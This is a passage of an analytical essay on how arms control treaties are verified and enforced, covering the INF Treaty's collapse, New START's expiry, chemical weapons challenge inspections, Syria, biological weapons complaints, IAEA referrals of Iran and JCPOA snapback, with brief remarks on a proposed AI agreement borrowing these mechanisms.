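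By February 2017, press reports said Russia had begun deploying its missile. That December, the Trump administration announced research on an American missile of the same class and economic penalties for organisations involved in the Russian one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Sets INF Response Strategy*. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, warned that new sanctions could derail the commission's next session (TASS, *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC’s meeting on INF Treaty*, 2017). The session went ahead from 12 to 14 December, and the commission's members declared that the treaty still mattered but reported no progress on the missile.

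Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until American officials publicly gave its Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017. It still said the range was below 500 km. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that the commission work out how Russia could prove this. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés the missile's container and launcher, and gave its range as 480 km. The United States and most of its allies stayed away, because observers cannot tell how far a missile flies by looking at it in a container.

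On 1 February 2019 the United States announced it was suspending its obligations and would withdraw in six months. Russia suspended its own obligations the next day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, but the figure, if accurate, contradicts Russia's claim about the missile's range.

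### Iklé's question: what happens after detection?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, published the article "After Detection—What?" in January 1961, when governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Deterrence, in his view, depended on whether the cheater would end up worse off. His earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), examined world opinion, the injured country's political reaction and two kinds of military response.

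Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, distinguishes these military responses. A "restorative" response puts the injured country in the position it would have had without a treaty. It deters poorly, because the cheater gains if nobody reacts and otherwise loses only the treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than if it had never signed, for example through a large military build-up.

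Democracies find it difficult to punish violations. A government must persuade the public that the evidence is authoritative and impartial, then ask voters to pay for more weapons and accept a greater risk of an arms race. The government may also have other plans that a confrontation would endanger. In the 1980s the Republican senator Wallop complained that Americans were quibbling over the technical details of Soviet violations instead of asking how two decades of arms control had affected their military position.

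The decision to build at Krasnoyarsk supports Iklé's main claim, because Soviet planners must have known that satellites would find such a large building. But the United States made its accusation public within months and pressed it for six years. Its most effective response was to withhold a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. That counts partly against Iklé, who had doubted that political penalties would work without military ones. The evidence is mixed, because Gorbachev was also under pressure from the cost of the arms race and from Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space.

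The American response to the 9M729 fits Iklé's argument better. Several years passed between the first tests and the public accusation. Critics in Congress suspected the Obama administration of delaying to protect New START and its hopes for further cuts, though the disguised tests would also have made a violation hard to prove. The eventual response was restorative, as the United States began research on a similar missile and then left the treaty, which freed Russia from its limits too. By then Russia had a missile ready for use, while the United States had no land-based missile of that type. The United States has since partly caught up, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

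The evidence about the Krasnoyarsk radar was also easier to judge. Anyone with a satellite photograph and a map could see that the radar was in the wrong place, whereas judging the range of the 9M729 required secret records of its flights. In 2016 the United States had still published little of its evidence, and other governments largely had to trust one side or the other.

Gorbachev's predecessors had chosen the site, so he could admit the violation more easily than Vladimir Putin could have. Putin had complained since 2007 that the INF Treaty prevented Russia from having missiles that nearby countries were free to build.

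The biggest difference was probably how much the governments wanted to keep each treaty. The ABM Treaty was the main legal obstacle to Reagan's planned missile defence, so the Soviet Union had a strong reason to avoid giving Washington an excuse to leave. By 2019, the INF Treaty was worth less to both sides. Russia wanted its 9M729 missile, and American officials objected that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the missiles the treaty denied the United States. A neutral inspector with access to the 9M729 might have settled the argument about its range, but probably could not have saved the treaty.

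### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and visa rules prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed the session the day before it was to begin, and it was not rescheduled. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to attend the commission.

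On 21 February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia promised to keep observing the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but also kept to the limits.

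The Americans responded with countermeasures. In March they stopped giving Russia their twice-yearly figures on nuclear forces. In June they also stopped reporting the movements of missiles and launchers, withheld data from missile tests and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. They notified Russia in advance and described the measures as proportionate and reversible, which are two of the conditions for countermeasures in the International Law Commission's articles. Russia did not return to compliance. It had already decided it could do without inspections and the exchange of data, so losing the American data put little pressure on it.

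The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In 2021, the two governments had used the one extension it allowed. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its main limits for another year while the two sides negotiated, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both governments saw a need for early talks. It also ruled out an informal agreement to keep the limits (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)).

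Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, defended Trump's decision to let New START lapse, arguing that the treaty ignored Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, also defended the decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026).

These criticisms of New START are reasonable, but they are not reasons to prefer no limits on Russia to some limits. The strongest argument against Putin's offer is that the United States could not check Russian warhead numbers as reliably without inspections. It can use satellites to count missile silos and submarines, but it cannot easily tell from them how many warheads each missile carries. China refuses to join reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so waiting for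 it could leave all three countries without limits for a long time.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to expect dialogue on nuclear arms control to resume (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed in December that no negotiations were under way.

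No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) describes how the two countries still notify each other of missile launches and run crisis communication centres around the clock. These arrangements reduce the risk of mistaking a test for an attack. But the Bilateral Consultative Commission ended with New START, so neither government has a commission in which to question the other about a suspected build-up.

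## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspections on demand that nobody has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the kind of neutral inspector that was missing from the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. The treaty, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons. Any member can demand that international inspectors visit any site on another member's territory at short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. This is called a challenge inspection, and no member has ever requested one.

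The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Convention. Its inspectors routinely visit sites that governments have declared. An Executive Council of 41 member governments supervises the work, and all member governments meet once a year as the Conference.

### From a question to an inspection

A member that suspects another of a violation can start by asking for an explanation. Under Article IX, the other government must reply within 10 days (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). In October 2021, 45 governments used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. A member can also send its question through the Council, which may ask experts to examine the evidence. After 60 days, the member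 can call for a special session of the Conference.

None of this is compulsory before a challenge inspection. The accuser's request must describe the suspected breach and the information behind it. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

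The default rule therefore favours the inspection. The accused needs 31 governments to vote overnight to block it, so a Council member that abstains or stays away in effect helps the accuser. In the commissions that the United States and Russia used, either side could block any result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows the challenge inspection for AI but reverses the default, since its Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus.

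The remaining deadlines are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice to the accused government | At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport |
| Transport to the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive, or 24 if the government has already declared the site |
| Entry to the site | 108 hours after they arrive |
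| Length of the inspection | 84 hours, unless the accused government agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the inspectors return to their office |

Inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the accused government protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The government may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers or let inspectors enter only a random selection of buildings. It may also limit laboratory tests to the chemicals on the Convention's lists and their breakdown products. But it must allow as much access as it can and make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

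The United States had first wanted stricter inspections. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty with inspections that no government could refuse. Few people expected the Soviet Union to agree, but it accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own military sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for more protection for those sites.

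### What happens after the report

The default rule changes once the inspectors have reported. The Council then decides whether anyone broke the Convention. That decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, so abstentions now help the accused.

Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend the membership rights of a government that ignores a request to correct a breach. For serious breaches it can recommend joint measures, such as trade restrictions, but the OPCW cannot impose economic sanctions itself. In especially grave cases, the Conference refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

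Article XIV of the Convention also covers the settlement of disputes, but it provides no binding referee. Members in a dispute must consult each other, and they can go to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The Council may offer to mediate. With the UN General Assembly's permission, the OPCW may ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which does not bind the parties.

### No requests since 1997

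In July 2025, the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). Nor had any member requested an "investigation of alleged use", the Convention's separate procedure for chemical attacks. There is no sign of a request since then. In a November 2026 speech, Britain accused Russia of repeated chemical attacks and asked for other measures without mentioning a challenge inspection (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

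The OPCW still prepares for a challenge inspection. In May 2025 it trained 13 inspectors in Slovakia with live chemical agents. Many governments are less prepared. At the end of that month, 51 members had not yet told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, although the Convention requires them to.

The OPCW's staff cannot make up for this reluctance, because they have no power to open an investigation on their own initiative (OPCW (2025)).

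### Why governments have not asked

One fear is that the inspectors would find nothing. An accused government gets 12 hours' notice and then another 108 hours before it must open the site, so it could have five days to clean up. Guards and inspectors record the vehicles that leave, and inspectors may examine lorries, but they may not search people or private cars. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government would present that as proof of innocence. The Council would also have to consider whether the accuser had abused the procedure and, if so, could make the accuser pay some of the inspection's costs.

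This risk varies by site. A large factory is hard to clean in five days, and nerve agents can leave traces for years, but a state might manage to clean a small laboratory in that time. Inspectors also have to look in the right place. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021) notes that the UN commission that searched Iraq in the 1990s had some good intelligence and military pressure behind it, yet could never guarantee that Iraq had disarmed. An inspection of three and a half days at one site would provide much less assurance.

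An accusation can also expose intelligence sources, as in the American and Soviet commissions. Even the coordinates of a building may reveal that somebody inside has talked. But a government need not hand over everything it knows, and it could sometimes rely on commercial satellite photographs. The United States already publishes annual reports accusing named countries of breaking the Convention, so it is evidently willing to reveal its suspicions, though not always the evidence for them.

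Retaliation is another worry, since the accused could demand an inspection in return. The governments best able to accuse others are mostly those with the most to hide from inspectors. The United States seems wary of being inspected. Its 1998 act implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention gives no such right. A small country with no secret military sites has less to fear, but it also has no spy satellites and seldom has enough evidence to request an inspection.

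The simplest explanation is that governments have found easier methods. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the OPCW has dealt with many shortcomings through informal questions and technical help. After a chemical attack, a country treating the victims can invite the OPCW in. Britain did so in 2018, after someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, and Germany did in 2020, while its doctors were treating Navalny. Neither case required a hostile government to admit inspectors, but the OPCW could identify only the poison, not the laboratory that made it.

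A challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory might have failed at that too. Novichok agents were not on the Convention's lists until June 2020, so in 2018 Russia could have tried to use managed access to exclude them from the tests.

An inspection on Russian territory would be of little use in the dispute over Ukraine. Britain accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. The Convention forbids this but lets governments keep the same chemicals for their police, so finding a store of them would not prove a breach. Ukraine has instead invited OPCW experts to examine evidence from the front. By October 2025 three of their reports had confirmed violations there, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russia. Britain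 now wants the OPCW to independently identify those responsible.

These substitutes explain fairly well why nobody requests a challenge inspection after an attack. They are less helpful in explaining why nobody requests one over a suspected secret stockpile, where there is no victim to invite the inspectors. In those cases, the fear of finding nothing and the wish to protect secrets probably matter more.

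### Syria: other investigations, vetoes and air strikes

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, but kept using chemical weapons. The dates show how diplomacy, investigation and force overlapped.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August 2013 | A sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, kills hundreds of people |
| 14 October 2013 | The Convention takes effect for Syria |
| 29 April 2014 | The OPCW announces a fact-finding mission |
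| 7 August 2015 | The Security Council creates a joint UN–OPCW body to name perpetrators |
| 28 February 2017 | Russia and China veto sanctions on Syria |
| 4 April 2017 | A sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun kills more than 80 people |
| 7 April 2017 | The United States fires 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base |
| 24 October to 17 November 2017 | Russia vetoes three attempts to extend the joint body, which closes |
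| 7 April 2018 | A chlorine attack in Douma kills about 43 people |
| 10 April 2018 | Russia vetoes a replacement for the joint body |
| 14 April 2018 | The United States, Britain and France bomb three Syrian sites |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members vote 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators |
| 8 April 2020 | The OPCW's new team publishes its first findings against Syria |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW members suspend Syria's voting rights |
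| 8 December 2024 | Rebels overthrow President Bashar al-Assad |
| 9 July 2026 | The OPCW restores Syria's rights |

A challenge inspection would have given inspectors little extra legal power in Syria. In September 2013 the Council had already told them to visit any site that a member linked to the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers the procedure after the Douma attack, but by then Syria had years of experience dealing with inspectors.

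The bombing of Barzeh, a research centre in Damascus, shows why governments worry about inspections that find nothing. The Council ordered regular inspections there in November 2016. The OPCW visited twice in 2017 and reported early the next year that it had seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France trusted their own intelligence over the inspectors' findings and bombed the centre, which they said was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

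The fact-finding mission worked with Syria's consent and could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. The joint body created in 2015 could name the perpetrators, and Russia voted for it. The body blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. Russia first vetoed an extension of its mandate two days before the body also blamed the government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia argued that the investigators had worked poorly and had not visited the town.

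The timing of the air strikes does not suggest that the three governments had exhausted the alternatives. In 2017 the United States struck three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, almost three months before the fact-finding mission confirmed the use of sarin. In 2018 the three governments struck on the day the OPCW's team reached Damascus. But waiting in 2018 would not have led to an official finding of who was responsible, because the joint body had closed and Russia had just vetoed its replacement.

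Britain called the 2018 strikes a humanitarian intervention, a legal justification that most governments reject. The 2017 strike did not stop the chemical attacks. Investigators have confirmed far fewer attacks since the 2018 strikes, but by then Assad was also winning the war and had less use for chemical weapons.

Members of the OPCW got around the vetoes in June 2018 by giving the organisation itself the power to name perpetrators. Russia objected that only the Security Council could grant such a power. The new team's first report blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 28 votes needed, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights. According to Newsday, no member had received such a penalty before.

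The suspension was also mild. Syria lost its vote, its right to hold office in the OPCW and its right to stand for the Executive Council until it had declared everything, according to the Oman Observer. The suspension came four years after the attacks in the first report, and Assad never met its conditions. By October 2024, Syria had amended its original declaration 20 times and OPCW experts had documented 26 problems with it (SNHR).

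Syria's new government invited the inspectors in, and they found dozens of undeclared weapons, as the OPCW announced in May 2026 (Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus that July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 munitions. Inspectors had worked in Syria for more than a decade without finding these weapons, and they needed the cooperation of somebody who knew where to look, so the fear that an inspection would find nothing was justified there.

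Outside military action still complicates the search. Israel, which never ratified the Convention, bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall. In October 2025 the Executive Council stressed that governments should avoid actions that might delay the work (OPCW (2025)). Money is another problem. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz (2026)) warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

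### Biological weapons: complaints without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. Members negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets. A member that suspects another of a breach can call a consultative meeting under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI.

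Cuba called the first such meeting in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects, *Thrips palmi*, over the province of Matanzas in October 1996. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make his plane visible to a passing Cuban airliner. Members met in Geneva in August 1997, and in December the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. Nobody had the authority to collect evidence in Cuba or examine the aircraft.

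In 2022 Russia used both procedures. It accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States described as public health facilities. A consultative meeting in August and September ended without agreement. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed that the Council's 15 members investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten abstained.

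Russia's proposal fell short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if the three permanent members hadn't opposed it. Russia's evidence was weak, and it was fighting a war against one of the countries it accused. But the investigators it proposed were governments, including Russia itself and one of the accused. The OPCW's experts work for an organisation that neither side controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable body that the ten abstaining governments could send.

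## Nuclear safeguards and Iran: referral to the Security Council, snapback and air strikes

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has its own inspectors and a procedure for reporting their findings to the Security Council. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The members it bars must accept safeguards, which are the accounting rules and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to bombs.

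The IAEA has referred Iran to the Security Council twice. Iran is subject to "snapback", a procedure that restores lifted sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Israel and the United States have also bombed Iran's nuclear plants, so the case shows how referral, snapback and force affect one another.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to every IAEA member, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still refuses, the Board can cut off technical aid, ask for the return of equipment and nuclear material, and suspend the state's membership rights.

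The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). Both resolutions would have failed under the chemical weapons organisation's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes on a board of this size.

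The Statute does not define non-compliance, which leaves the Director General and the Board some discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

The Board also has some freedom over timing. The Statute says it "shall" report non-compliance, and New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that this makes reporting mandatory. But safeguards agreements with individual countries are looser. East Germany's, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), said the Board "may" report a state if it cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board first had to give the government every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

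Neither text sets a deadline. The Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council five months later. After the second finding, it took 15 months to report. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, the Board chose not to report at five meetings because it wanted to give Iran time to cooperate.

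### What followed each referral

According to Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (2023), the Board had reported six countries by 2023. The table adds Iran's second referral.

| Year | Country | Reason | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iraq | A secret weapons programme, discovered after the Gulf War | Condemned Iraq, which it had already ordered to disarm |
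| 1992 | Romania | A new government reported its predecessor's secret plutonium work | None; the report was for information only |
| 1993 | North Korea | Discrepancies in its declarations and a refused inspection | Called on it to comply, but imposed no sanctions until 2006 |
| 2004 | Libya | A secret programme that Libya had agreed to give up | Welcomed Libya's decision |
| 2006 | Iran | Nearly two decades of undeclared nuclear work | Six resolutions by 2010, four of them with sanctions |
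| 2011 | Syria | An undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | None |
| 2026 | Iran | Unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites | Debated Iran in October; Russia and China can veto new measures |

Of the Board's referrals to the Council, only the first referral of Iran led to sanctions within a year. Romania and Libya were already cooperating, and the Council had taken charge of Iraq's disarmament before the Board reported Iraq. In 2006 Russia and China were willing to vote for sanctions on Iran. The sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, but together with American and European restrictions on its oil and banks, they probably helped bring it to the negotiations that produced the 2015 deal.

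By 2026 Russia and China opposed even discussing Iran's nuclear programme in the Security Council. On 27 October the Council voted 11 to 2 to hear the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Russia and China could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The referral itself added no sanctions.

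### North Korea's disputed withdrawal

In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, an extra visit outside its normal schedule, of two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it responded to the pressure by giving notice of withdrawal from the NPT. Fisher and Mayhew found that the IAEA had not used special inspections again. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, they have become a largely theoretical power.

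Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice expired, after talks with the United States. The next year, it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

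On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. Many governments replied that it had to start the notice period again. Even then, its membership could have ended in April 2003, so some also argued that it had not given adequate reasons for leaving, or that a state should not escape responsibility for a breach by leaving.

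The NPT has no clause that sends disputes to a court or arbitrator, and its members have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. The chairs of their meetings have kept North Korea's nameplate themselves, which avoids deciding whether to put it on the table. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions until after the country had tested missiles and a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Council then demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the treaty, but North Korea did not do so.

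### The arbitration clause nobody has used

The IAEA's agreements with its members provide for a binding referee. It negotiates them from a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 22, if a state and the IAEA cannot settle a dispute about what the agreement means or how it applies, either can take it to binding arbitration. Each names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If they have not done so within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

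The arbitration clause excludes disputes about a Board finding that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been diverted, and about the Board's resulting measures. During the negotiations, governments considered letting arbitrators hear such disputes but decided this would weaken the Board. The exclusion also stops an accused state from using arbitration to delay a referral.

When Fisher and Mayhew wrote, neither the IAEA nor any state had used the clause. They point out that it could not have applied to any of the six cases they list, because all six concerned possible diversion. They suggest it might suit other disputes, such as when a government persistently obstructs inspectors, but warn that losing a case would damage the IAEA's credibility.

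Iran and the IAEA now have a legal disagreement that arbitrators could in principle decide. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports Iran's argument that it need not accept full monitoring as long as the United States threatens to attack it. Grossi maintains that no circumstances can suspend the safeguards agreement. The disagreement is about how the agreement applies, though the IAEA could answer that it is inseparable from the Board's finding in June 2025. Iran might also hesitate to request arbitration, since a ruling against it would remove its main excuse for keeping inspectors out.

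### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped uranium enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years. Enrichment increases the share of uranium's fissile isotope, which is necessary before uranium can fuel most power reactors or a bomb. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%.

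Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal, in the text published by the German Federal Foreign Office, set out how a participant could complain that another was breaking its commitments.

| Step | Time limit | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission, made up of the participants | 15 days | The participants could settle the issue |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at the same time | 15 days | Ministers could settle the issue; the board could give only a non-binding opinion |
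| Joint Commission again, to consider the board's opinion | 5 days | The participants could settle the issue |
| UN Security Council | 30 days | Sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted |

A complaint could therefore restore sanctions in 65 days, 35 under the deal's dispute process and 30 at the Council. The participants could extend the first two steps only by consensus, so the accused government could not delay the process without the complainant's consent.

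After a short delay and some discussion, a state could act on its own judgement that Iran had cheated, without a finding by a third party. Each side in the dispute would appoint one member of the advisory board, and the third would be independent, but the complainant could ignore the board's opinion. It needed only to consider the problem unresolved and to "deem" it significant non-performance. It could then stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

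Iran could complain too, but its only real remedy was to stop complying, and it said in the deal that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds for stopping. Snapback would therefore probably destroy the deal, which made it a poor response to small violations.

### Turning the veto round

Normally, a government that wanted to restore sanctions would propose a resolution to the Council, and any permanent member could veto it. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the Council would instead vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted. Sievers and Daws (2020) explain this procedure in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*.

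Once a participant reported significant non-performance, the Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* lifting the sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to propose it. If the Council did not adopt the resolution in time, six earlier resolutions on Iran would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution. The sanctions would also return if the resolution got fewer than the nine votes it needed, so the votes of the ten elected members mattered too.

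The WTO similarly made its rulings hard to block by requiring a consensus to stop them. Russia and China agreed to give up their ability to protect Iran from the old sanctions, but only under an arrangement due to expire on 18 October 2025.

### How governments used the procedure and went around it

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and began restoring American sanctions. He did not first bring a complaint to the Joint Commission, and the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. His main objections were that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The dispute procedure was designed to deal with broken commitments, so it was of little use to a government that wanted to change the commitments themselves.

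Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in stages, claiming that the deal's own dispute clause entitled it to do so. On 14 January 2020, after Iran had abandoned the last operational limits on its enrichment, Britain, France and Germany took a complaint to the Joint Commission. Sievers and Daws note that the Europeans were widely reported to be trying to save the deal. The participants extended the 15-day discussion, then on 4 February extended it indefinitely, according to a timeline in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

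On 20 August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself to restore the sanctions. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. The Europeans answered that it had stopped being one when it left the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members rejected the American notification, and the Council's presidents refused to put a resolution to a vote. The United States nevertheless declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned. Almost every other government ignored this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

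Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Iran had enriched uranium to 60% before the attacks described below and restricted inspections after them. The Europeans had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief and nine voted against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

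Without the reversed veto, Russia or China could have blocked the return of sanctions, even though a majority of the Council opposed further relief.

Iran, Russia and China say that the sanctions never returned. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal and so could not complain about Iran, and that Resolution 2231 and all the old sanctions expired in October 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records Russia making the first argument against both the Europeans and the United States.

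That argument has some basis. The Europeans had failed to preserve most of the trade that Iran expected from the deal, and in October 2023 they kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's own breaches. But unlike the United States in 2020, they had remained participants. Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant and did not explicitly require that participant to have complied with the deal itself. The Europeans' reading is stronger, but no court has authority to confirm it.

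The dispute has made the restored sanctions hard to supervise. The Council's sanctions committee has no chair because its members cannot agree on one. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor violations, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Under snapback, no member could veto the return of sanctions, but the committee still works by consensus and the panel's mandate needs an ordinary resolution, which can be vetoed.

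### Osirak, 1981

States have also attacked nuclear plants to stop weapons programmes, and one draft agreement on AI treats such strikes as a precedent. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to completion. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq planned to use the reactor to make bombs. It also said it had to strike before the reactor started operating, because a later attack could have spread radiation over Baghdad.

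Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA had found no diversion at its declared sites. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The United States voted for the resolution after making sure it contained no sanctions. Israel paid no compensation and did not open its facilities to inspection.

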